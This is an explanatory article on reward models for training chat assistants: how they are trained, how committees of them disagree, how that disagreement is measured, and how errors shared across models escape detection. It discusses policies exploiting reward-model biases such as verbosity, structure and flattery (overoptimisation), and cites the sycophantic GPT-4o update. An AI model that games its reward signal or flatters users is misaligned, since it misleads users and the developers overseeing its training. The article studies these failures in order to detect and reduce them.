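# Choosing, averaging or deferring when reward models disagree

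## Reward models and why there are several to choose from

A reward model is a program that scores how good an answer to a prompt is. It is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Developers train it on people's comparisons of answers, then use it in place of people, who are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a chat assistant produces during training. Errors in the scores matter because the scores shape what the assistant learns.

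A developer usually has more than one reward model to choose from. They can train several on the same comparisons or download dozens that others have published, and these models will rank some answers differently. The developer can then pick one, combine their scores, or treat the disagreement as a reason to look more closely.

### From comparisons to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. The label comes from a person or, often enough, from another model. To get from labels to scores, almost everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

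P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a margin of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

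averaged over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, answer A is "Canberra", answer B is "Sydney", and the label favours A. A half-trained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2. The margin is −1, the predicted probability of the correct label is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The training step pushes the margin up in proportion to 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Some steps later, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The margin is now 2, the probability is 0.88, the loss is 0.13, and the push has fallen to 0.12. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore have little effect on further training.

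The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that one can therefore add any constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing the predicted preferences. A score of 4 from one reward model may not mean the same thing as a 4 from another, which complicates averaging them. Some newer reward models read both answers and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning, instead of scoring each answer separately.

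The labels are unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent, so even an excellent reward model will disagree with many of the labels.

### What developers do with the score

The policy is the language model whose answers a reward model scores. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of answers that users see. The usual measure of that shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 6 for n = 1,000. Larger divergences soon require a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues stopped at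 12,500 answers per prompt, a divergence of roughly 8.4, and generating and scoring those answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity to maximise is

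average score − λ × KL(policy, starting policy).

A large λ keeps the policy close to its starting point, where its outputs are more likely to resemble the reward model's training data. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, this does not correct the reward model's mistakes. It also limits changes that would improve the policy.

Both methods search for answers with high scores, and some answers have high scores because the reward model overrates them. Push hard enough and the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a trick that much later work has copied. Human labels in the necessary quantity would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans, trained smaller proxy models on its labels,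 and optimised policies against the proxies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve climbs, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back at its starting level by d = α/β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a logarithm in place of the last d. The drift penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence; it acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

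If a proxy were just true quality plus well-behaved random noise, selecting on it would still raise true quality, only more slowly. The gold score fell, so the proxies must have more systematic errors in the region the search reaches. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests what those errors might be. In its experiments on reward models and language-model judges, the models favoured the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 per cent of the time, and on vagueness and jargon they departed from human preference in more than half of cases. A policy can exploit the preference for structure by writing bulleted lists, which it can learn much faster than it can learn to give correct answers.

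How far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model depends on how much preference data the model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and risks harm. They tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the square root is the less certain part. Either way, the gain grows slowly with data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by about 40 per cent, so more labels help but will not solve the problem.

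In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says one likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in offline evaluations and in trials with a small group of users, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

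### Where a pool of candidates comes from

The easiest way to get several reward models is to train the same one several times with different random seeds. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the seed changed only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. One can also train each model on its own resampled version of the preference data, but Coste and colleagues gave every model the full set because training on less made each of them worse. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, lists variants that need less compute because the reward models share one large language model and differ only in a small scoring head or a small set of adapted weights.

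Candidates made this way have a lot in common. To get more variety, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and then fine-tuned each one five times, for 25 reward models per task and size. Few developers can afford that for large models, but they can start from different existing base models instead. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. Training on about 100,000 preference pairs brought the two close together, but reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed after that many. These tests mostly use one-word answers, so they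 are better evidence that the base model affects scores than of how much the effect matters for a page of advice.

Finally, there are many public models to choose from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than a hundred on a test where the model must find the one correct answer among four. Near the top of its mid-2025 table, a reward model from Databricks averaged 80.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5. Their averages were close, but Gemini scored higher on mathematics (89.8 to 74.0) and the Databricks model scored higher on keeping to the topic (94.2 to 80.5). *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found stark differences in how ten leading public reward models rank one-word answers, even between models from the same developer.

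It is normal to use an off-the-shelf reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, uses a public reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B for its last stage of reinforcement learning, and puts that stage last because a learned reward is easy to game. The developers left out prompts with complex constraints because they found that the reward model could not reliably assess them. They might have predicted this weakness from the model's score of 50.0 on precise instruction-following, but not from its leaderboard average of 78.4.

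### Why equal accuracy leaves the choice open

The obvious way to choose a reward model is to test every candidate on held-out preference pairs and keep the most accurate, but several candidates often score about the same. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) addresses the same problem in general machine learning, and calls a group of models with similar accuracy but different individual predictions a "Rashomon set".

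Suppose, for example, that in every training pair the correct answer is also the longer one. One reward model has learned to score correctness and another has learned to score length. Both get every held-out pair right, because the held-out pairs have the same quirk, so the data give no reason to prefer either model. But given a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the two models rank them in opposite orders. A policy trained against the length model will produce many long wrong answers, so the training itself creates the cases on which the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in real reward models, which had nearly identical held-out accuracy but diverged on the answers of optimised policies.

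Even a reward model with a clear lead in accuracy may not train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges of creative writing that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed data at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained with the other judges reached higher quality, as rated by a larger reference model. This doesn't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, the reference model itself answered without reasoning, and a small follow-up with another reference model was inconclusive. It does show that the ranking of judges on fixed data can reverse when policies are optimised against them.

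Benchmark scores seem to predict results better in best-of-n, where the answers still come from the original policy, than in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 results. In reinforcement learning, reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, and high-scoring models built on a different base model from the policy's often did badly.

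### Three responses and how to judge them

A developer often has a committee, meaning a set of candidate reward models that score the same answers, with no decisive reason to trust one over the others. A pair of answers is agreed if all members prefer the same one and contested if they split. The developer can use one member throughout, choose a member for each prompt, or combine the members by averaging or voting. The developer can also respond to a split by lowering the score, asking for more human labels, or deferring, which means handing the decision to a stronger and more expensive judge.

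Whether it is best to choose one reward model, average several or defer depends on what one counts. In an invented example, three reward models judge 1,000 preference pairs and each gets 200 wrong. All three agree on 700 pairs, including 60 that they all get wrong. They disagree on the other 300.

| Response | Wrong verdicts | Of these, on agreed pairs | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one model | 200 | 60 | 0 |
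| Majority vote | 180 | 60 | 0 |
| Defer contested pairs to a faultless person | 60 | 60 | 300 |

Voting barely reduces the number of wrong verdicts, while deferring to people reduces it a lot. But people also make mistakes, especially on hard pairs. The vote gets 120 of the 300 contested pairs wrong, or 40 per cent, so deferring to a person who errs that often adds cost without reducing errors.

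The third column matters more for oversight because its 60 errors are shared, so no method that relies on disagreement can find them. Disagreement gives someone a reason to check a pair, but a shared error looks exactly like a correct verdict. A method that lowers the total number of errors while making everyone more confident in the agreed pairs could make it harder for a developer to notice the next sycophantic update.

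The last column is human time, which runs out quickly. Each training step in the reinforcement-learning stages of *Rufus-Air* samples between 4,096 and 8,192 answers. If one answer in a hundred needed a person, people would have to make about 40 to 80 judgements before the next step could begin.

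## How disagreement between reward models is measured

Before developers can respond to disagreement, they need a way to measure it. The obvious way is to look at how far apart the committee's scores for an answer are, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

| Reward model | Score for A | Score for B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
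| 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Models 1 and 2 differ by five points on each answer, but both score A above B by the same margin and give A a 73 per cent chance of being better. Model 3's score for A is only one point below model 1's, but model 3 scores B higher than A.

### Why raw scores mislead

The trouble comes from the constant that one can add to all of a prompt's scores without changing the preferences. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and the constant turns it into

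r(x, y) + C(x),

where C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. The training loss stays the same too, so more data would not help. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that even infinitely many preference pairs would leave the constant open. A wide spread of scores may therefore mean that the models have learned different preferences, or only that they have ended up with different constants.

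The constants also make some ways of combining scores unreliable. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum "meaningless" when each model has its own C(x). In the example, the median score is 2 for A and 3 for B, so B has the higher median although two of the three models score A higher. Subtracting 5 from both of model 2's scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, but the medians become 2 for A and 1 for B, which reverses the ranking. The mean avoids this problem for answers to the same prompt, because each constant shifts both averages equally.

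Real reward model scores shift a lot from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six public reward models, but about zero for human ratings on the same prompts. The free constant can't fully explain this, because three of the six models were trained on ratings of single answers, which penalises a wrong constant.

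### Putting the models on a common scale

The simplest remedy is to compare margins, where the constants cancel. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, computed the variance of ten reward models' scores for each preferred answer in four benchmark sets. The variance averaged more than 4 in every set, but differing constants could have produced that, so they also computed the variance of the margins. It was substantial too, which means that the models had learned different preferences.

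Another remedy is to centre the scores, so that they average zero for each prompt. The example then becomes (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 1), and the first two models are visibly the same. One can do this after training by subtracting the average, or during training by adding a small penalty to the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues use

η × (r(preferred answer) + r(rejected answer))²,

where η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. Xu and colleagues avoid the constant altogether by training a model that reads both answers and outputs the margin directly.

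Centring does not change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, but it can discard information that is useful for comparing answers across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to pick the best 30 per cent of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. They scored the answers with and without centring, taking each prompt's baseline from separately generated answers. Centring lowered the average human rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts in the pool had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. A developer therefore has more reason to avoid centring when filtering a dataset than when comparing several reward models' scores for a pair of answers.

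Margins can also differ in scale. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), an evaluation of 27 reward models, treats the scale of the scores as arbitrary and warns against comparing raw margins across models. If all of model 3's scores in the example were tripled, its margin would be −6 and it would appear to disagree much more strongly, even though its rankings would be the same. This is probably a small problem for models that one developer trained in the same way on the same data, but it matters more for a committee of public models with different training objectives.

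Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put models on a common scale with

calibrated score = (raw score − μ) / τ,

where each model has its own μ and τ, fitted on data set aside for the purpose. They warn that this won't remove constants that vary by prompt, because μ is one number for all prompts. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers, instead subtracts each model's mean and divides by its standard deviation separately for each prompt. That deals with both problems but needs all the candidate answers in advance. It also goes too far when there are only two answers with one score each: the normalised margin is then always 1.41 or −1.41, however strong or weak the preference was, so all that survives is each model's vote.

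### Measures of disagreement

When the margins are on a common scale, the most direct measure of disagreement is their standard deviation. If three models give margins of 1, 1 and −2, the mean is zero and the squares add up to 6. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73.

The vote split, here two to one for A, is cruder. It ignores both scale and constants, which makes it convenient for a mixed committee, but it counts a margin of 0.01 as much as a margin of 10. Allowing ties can reduce this problem. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), for instance, treats two scores as equivalent when they differ by less than 10 per cent of the spread.

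Mutual information takes more work to compute. It uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. To get the mutual information, convert each margin into a probability that A is better, then calculate

mutual information = H(average probability) − average of the individual H values.

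The three models give A probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.12. Their average is 0.53, which has an entropy of 0.998 bits. The individual entropies are 0.84, 0.84 and 0.53 bits, averaging 0.74. The difference, about 0.26 bits, is the expected information from a single new label on the pair about which model is right, assuming one of the three is right and each is equally likely to be.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced a measure of disagreement called BALD, as a rule for picking the next example to label. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that BALD is high when the committee's combined prediction is uncertain but each member's own prediction is confident.

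The measures can rank the same pairs very differently. Only the first row of this table comes from the example above, and the others are invented to show the contrast.

| Margins | Standard deviation | Vote | Average chance for A | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −2 | 1.73 | 2–1 | 53% | 0.26 |
| 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0 | 3–0 | 53% | 0 |
| 4, 8, 12 | 4.00 | 3–0 | 99% | 0.01 |
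| 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.12 | 2–1 | 51% | 0.002 |

The third pair has the largest standard deviation even though all the models are nearly certain that A is better, so standard deviation is misleading there if the aim is to find doubtful verdicts. The models disagree about which response is better in the fourth pair, but they differ only slightly, and a person might well call it a tie. Mutual information is appropriately low for both pairs, but it depends on the models' probabilities being accurate, so errors in the models' scales distort it. None of these measures detects errors that the models share.

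Disagreement over a list of answers can be measured by comparing how two reward models rank them. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt at intervals during reinforcement learning and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the answers identically and −1 when they rank them in reverse. The correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak drift penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. They also found that two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Neither measure changes when a constant is added to a model's scores or when the scores are multiplied by a positive number.

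### Model uncertainty and label noise

The first two rows of the table have the same average prediction, 53 per cent for A, for different reasons. In the first row, two models are fairly confident in A and one is confident in B. More comparisons of this kind should show which are wrong. This is model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, which means that the data so far don't settle which of several models is right.

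In the second row, every model predicts 53 per cent. The entropy of the average and the average entropy are both 0.998 bits, so the mutual information is zero. Such a prediction fits a pair on which people are almost evenly divided, or on which one person might answer differently on different days. This is label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. A thousand more labels would make the 53 per cent estimate more precise, but the next label would be just as hard to predict.

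*RewardUQ* writes the split as

total entropy = mutual information + average entropy,

where the mutual information is the model uncertainty and the average entropy is the label noise. For the main example, this is 0.26 + 0.74 = 1.00, so model uncertainty makes up about a quarter of the total. There is a similar formula with variances, and by that one it makes up a third (0.083 out of 0.249). The exact fraction therefore depends on the choice of formula, though both formulas give zero for the second row.

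A single reward model's predicted probability does not show whether labellers disagree or the model lacks relevant training data. A prediction of 53 per cent could come from a model that has seen many evenly divided labels, or from one that has seen nothing similar and has a margin near zero by chance. Paying for more labels makes sense in the second case but much less in the first.

The standard version of the split assumes that each answer has one fixed true score and that all the randomness is in the labels. Some reward models instead output a mean and a variance for each score, so that the reward itself is noisy. *RewardUQ* shows that this extra noise pulls the predicted preference towards 50 per cent. The split also assumes that the committee is a fair sample of the models that fit the data. If its members are nearly identical, they will agree even where the data leave plenty of room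 for doubt, and the formula will underestimate model uncertainty.

### Ways to build a committee

The most thorough way to get a fair sample is to train each member of the committee separately, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of members. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of parameters that different designs need. In the table, k is the number of members, M the size of the underlying language model, L the size of a scoring layer and A the size of an adapter. The last row applies the same count to dropout.

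| Committee | Parameters | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | All the weights |
| Several heads | M + kL | The scoring layer |
| Low-rank adapters | M + kL + kA | The scoring layer and small changes inside the model |
| Dropout | M + L | Which units are switched off |

One reward model of the kind Banerjee and colleagues used takes up 9.34 gigabytes, so ten would need about 90. Memory is often the tighter limit. Zhang and colleagues could use three separate reward models for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, because they would have had to load all three during training.

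Separate models can also learn from different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), every member starts from the same pretrained model with a new random scoring layer, and a coin flip decides whether each comparison gets a weight of 2 or 0 for that member. Each member therefore trains on about half the comparisons, and any two share about a quarter of the full set. This form of bootstrapping makes the members more varied but less accurate, which is why Coste and colleagues decided against resampling.

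Training several scoring heads on one reward model takes far less compute and memory than training several separate models. Banerjee and colleagues partly trained one reward model, froze the language model inside it, and trained ten heads in parallel. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable parameters, and it fits in about 9.34 gigabytes. But all ten heads score an answer from the same internal representation. If that representation leaves out something important, such as whether a citation is real, no head can recover it.

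Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise in which each member adds its own small set of trained weights to the layers of a large model whose original weights stay fixed, so each can process the answer a little differently. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did not work well on a language model with no training as a reward model. They had to fine-tune the whole model on one set of preference data first, then train the adapters on another. The members of their committee share that first round of training, so they are less independent than their separate adapters might suggest.

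Dropout makes it possible to estimate disagreement with only one trained model. It switches off a random selection of the model's units, and is normally used during training to prevent overfitting. If dropout stays on after training, repeated scores for the same answer vary, and can be treated as if they came from different models. Developers usually train reward models without dropout, which makes the result an inexact estimate of model uncertainty, but *Discretizing Reward Models* found it useful in practice.

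None of these lower-compute designs provides as much variety as using models with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model selected responses, others with the same pretraining seed rated those responses higher than reward models from other seeds did. Reward models built from one pretrained model will share some of that bias, even if their scoring layers differ.

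### Uncertainty from a single model

Some methods don't use a committee of reward models. The crudest treats a small margin between two responses' scores as a sign of uncertainty, but this doesn't distinguish model uncertainty from label noise.

A Bayesian last layer does better at little extra cost. The language model turns each answer into a list of numbers z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Instead of settling on one set of weights, the method estimates a whole distribution of weights that fit the data. The uncertainty of a score is then

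u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where H is a matrix that adds up the differences between preferred and rejected answers in the training data. If the training pairs often differed in some feature, the data say a lot about its weight, and u stays small for answers that depend on it. An answer with features that rarely varied in training gets a large u. The calculation takes the language model's representation as given, so it can't register doubt about the representation itself.

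Xu and colleagues measure distance from the training data. Their model takes a pair of answers and calculates a margin g, then divides it by an uncertainty u that grows as the pair gets less like the training pairs. They interpret g as reflecting label noise, so it can be small because people are divided, and u as reflecting model uncertainty, so it can be large because the pair is unfamiliar. The method needs one pass through one model, and a constraint on the model's layers helps keep dissimilar pairs apart in its internal representation. On two benchmarks, accuracy fell as u rose, as it should if u is to signal when to use a stronger judge.

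Distance and disagreement don't always match, though. A reward model that has learned to score length instead of correctness may give a pair with a short correct answer a small distance and a confident wrong margin. A committee would flag the pair if at least one member had learned to score correctness. Conversely, a pair about an unfamiliar subject may be far from the training data and still easy to judge.

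### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four of these methods under the same conditions: a committee of 20 small neural-network heads, a committee of eight low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian last layer. Unlike the others, the dropout version trains a policy directly on preference pairs and calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely training has made that answer.

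The researchers started from Qwen3, a general-purpose family of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2. Skywork's developers had already trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required. They chose settings on a dataset of about 62,000 pairs, repeated the training on two others of about 77,000 and 273,000, and tested everything on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

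Each method gives every answer a score and an uncertainty, which together define an interval. A verdict counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers do not overlap. The additive constant can make them overlap even when the models agree. Models 1 and 2 from the opening example agree exactly, but their average scores for the two answers are 4.5 and 3.5, both with standard deviations of about 3.5, so the intervals overlap heavily. After centring, the standard deviations are zero and the verdict is confident. *RewardUQ* includes the centring penalty for its heads and adapters, and describes it as a crucial step that people often overlook.

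The main metric rewards confident correct verdicts and penalises confident wrong ones. Let a be the accuracy, CT the share of all pairs with a confident correct verdict, and CF the share with a confident wrong one. The ranking score is

CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

A model that is right on 80 per cent of pairs and confident about all of them scores 0.95 − 0.56 = 0.40. A model with the same accuracy that is confident and right on 60 per cent of pairs, and confident and wrong on 5 per cent, scores 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.58. The second model scores higher because it is unconfident about most of its mistakes, even though it is also unconfident about some correct verdicts. The paper also measures calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

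The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the 20 heads on the 62,000-pair dataset. Model size and starting model affected the results more than the method did. The Bayesian layer and the heads, which both keep the language model frozen, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from plain Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the model's internal layers during training.

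Larger models brought diminishing returns. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but confident mistakes did not fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose. The researchers attribute the weaker gains to overconfidence in the larger models. Most of the smaller models' predictions were close to 50 per cent, and those further from it were slightly overconfident. Calibration was otherwise similar across methods, apart from some unstable cases such as the 20 heads on the largest Qwen3 model.

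I would not read much into the exact order of the methods, given that the width of the intervals is partly a choice.

The researchers multiplied the uncertainty by 2 for the heads and dropout but by 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. A different multiplier would change which verdicts count as confident. The Skywork models' advantage may also come as much from their 26 million extra preference pairs as from anything about uncertainty.

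The comparison has two larger gaps. It uses a fixed benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the methods work on answers from a policy during optimisation, where reward models diverge most. It also leaves out committees of fully separate models and those with different pretraining. For a developer who already has a good public reward model, adding a Bayesian layer or a set of heads takes little compute and is a reasonable place to start, but every score will still depend on that one model's representation of the answer.

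## Errors that every model shares

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on questions with known answers. All five tended to prefer a wrong answer stated flatly to a wrong answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. A committee of these five would often agree on the wrong answer when only the correct one was hedged.

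Length bias varied between models. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. A committee with both kinds would split on many pairs of answers that differ in length.

### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab work out what happens to shared errors when a developer averages the scores. With the models on a common scale, they write model j's score for an answer as

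score = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is the model's constant for the prompt, and eⱼ is its error on this particular answer. Suppose there are J models, each with error variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. To get the variance of the average error, add J variances of s² to J(J − 1) covariances of ρs², then divide by J²:

variance of the average error = s²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

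Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean, dividing by J. If centring has removed the prompt constants, then

expected disagreement = s²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to s². Each model's error is the average error plus that model's departure from it, and disagreement measures only the departures. The table gives some values for four models.

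| Error variance of each model | Correlation | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The first three committees have equally accurate members, but the third, which disagrees least, has the worst average. Its members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, so averaging the four models removes only 7.5 per cent of the error variance. The fourth committee disagrees just as little because its members are more accurate, and its average has 1/37 of the third's error variance. A developer who saw only the disagreement of 0.075 could not tell which of these two committees they had.

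### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A cleverer statistic would not help. Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing computed from the scores alone can identify a shared error. Take any pattern h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Replace the true quality q with q + h, and every model's error eⱼ with eⱼ − h. The score is then

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

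which is what it was before. The same scores therefore fit two different accounts of which answers are good. The average, the vote and the mutual information are also the same under both.

Suppose every model in a committee scores a flattering answer 2 points above a plain one. The flattering answer may be 2 points better, or the answers may be equally good and every model may overrate flattery, in which case h is −1 for the flattering answer and +1 for the plain one. No number of additional scores from the same models would distinguish these two explanations. Adding a model that dislikes flattery would split the committee, but the split would not show which side was right.

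To detect an error that every model shares, the developer needs information from a source other than the reward models, such as a human label, an answer key or a test that runs the code. The alternative is to assume something about how the errors arise, but the scores can't confirm that assumption either.

Outside checks also contain errors. If a check's errors have variance τ² and are unrelated to the models' errors, measuring every model against it adds τ² to each variance and each covariance, just as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab simulated a committee whose average error had a true variance of 0.625. When they measured it against a check with an error variance of 1, the variance appeared to be 1.63. They recovered the right value by measuring against two checks with unrelated errors and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which excludes each check's errors.

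Two extra reward models may not be good enough for this. The rank correlation between the two that Afrin and Shihab tried was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality there.

### What best-of-n can exploit

Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest average score, so it favours answers that the committee overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage. Let v be the variance of the average error and b the average prompt constant. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

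b + √(2v log n).

The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the truly best of the n answers, is at most 2√(2v log n). The constant cancels because it is the same for every answer to the prompt.

With n = 16, the square-root term is 2.35 for a single model, 2.26 for four models with a correlation of 0.9, and 1.18 for the four uncorrelated models in the first row of the table. The correlated committee therefore offers almost no more protection than a single model. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 raises its term from 2.26 to 3.57. These are upper limits, and the one for lost quality is very loose. In simulations of 120 settings, the average loss never exceeded 12 per cent of that limit.

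To apply the bound, a developer needs a reliable upper limit on v. Afrin and Shihab tried to get one from 80 pairs of answers to school maths problems, using the answer key as one of their two checks. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the resulting guarantee was no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. That allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it 36-fold, to the size of the estimate, would take about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to answers from the distribution the developer sampled, and training a policy against the committee changes that distribution.

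### How many independent votes a committee is worth

The variance formula also gives a simple way to express the cost of correlation. Averaging J models with correlated errors is as good as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

equally accurate models with uncorrelated errors. This is the effective number of votes. As J grows it approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 no number of models is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

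Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured error correlation among nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 items each labeled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 1.99.

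All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence items, or 5.1 per cent. Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if their errors had been independent. The models split between the two wrong labels on 22 of the 51 and all chose the same wrong label on the other 29, which made up 9.1 per cent of the 319 unanimous verdicts. Some of this may be due to ambiguous items, because the "correct" label is only what most of the 100 people chose. But on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

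Changing the prompt wording or the randomness of the output made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the effective number to 1.94.

More accurate judges may share a larger proportion of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were together equivalent to only 1.4 on 400 preference pairs. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

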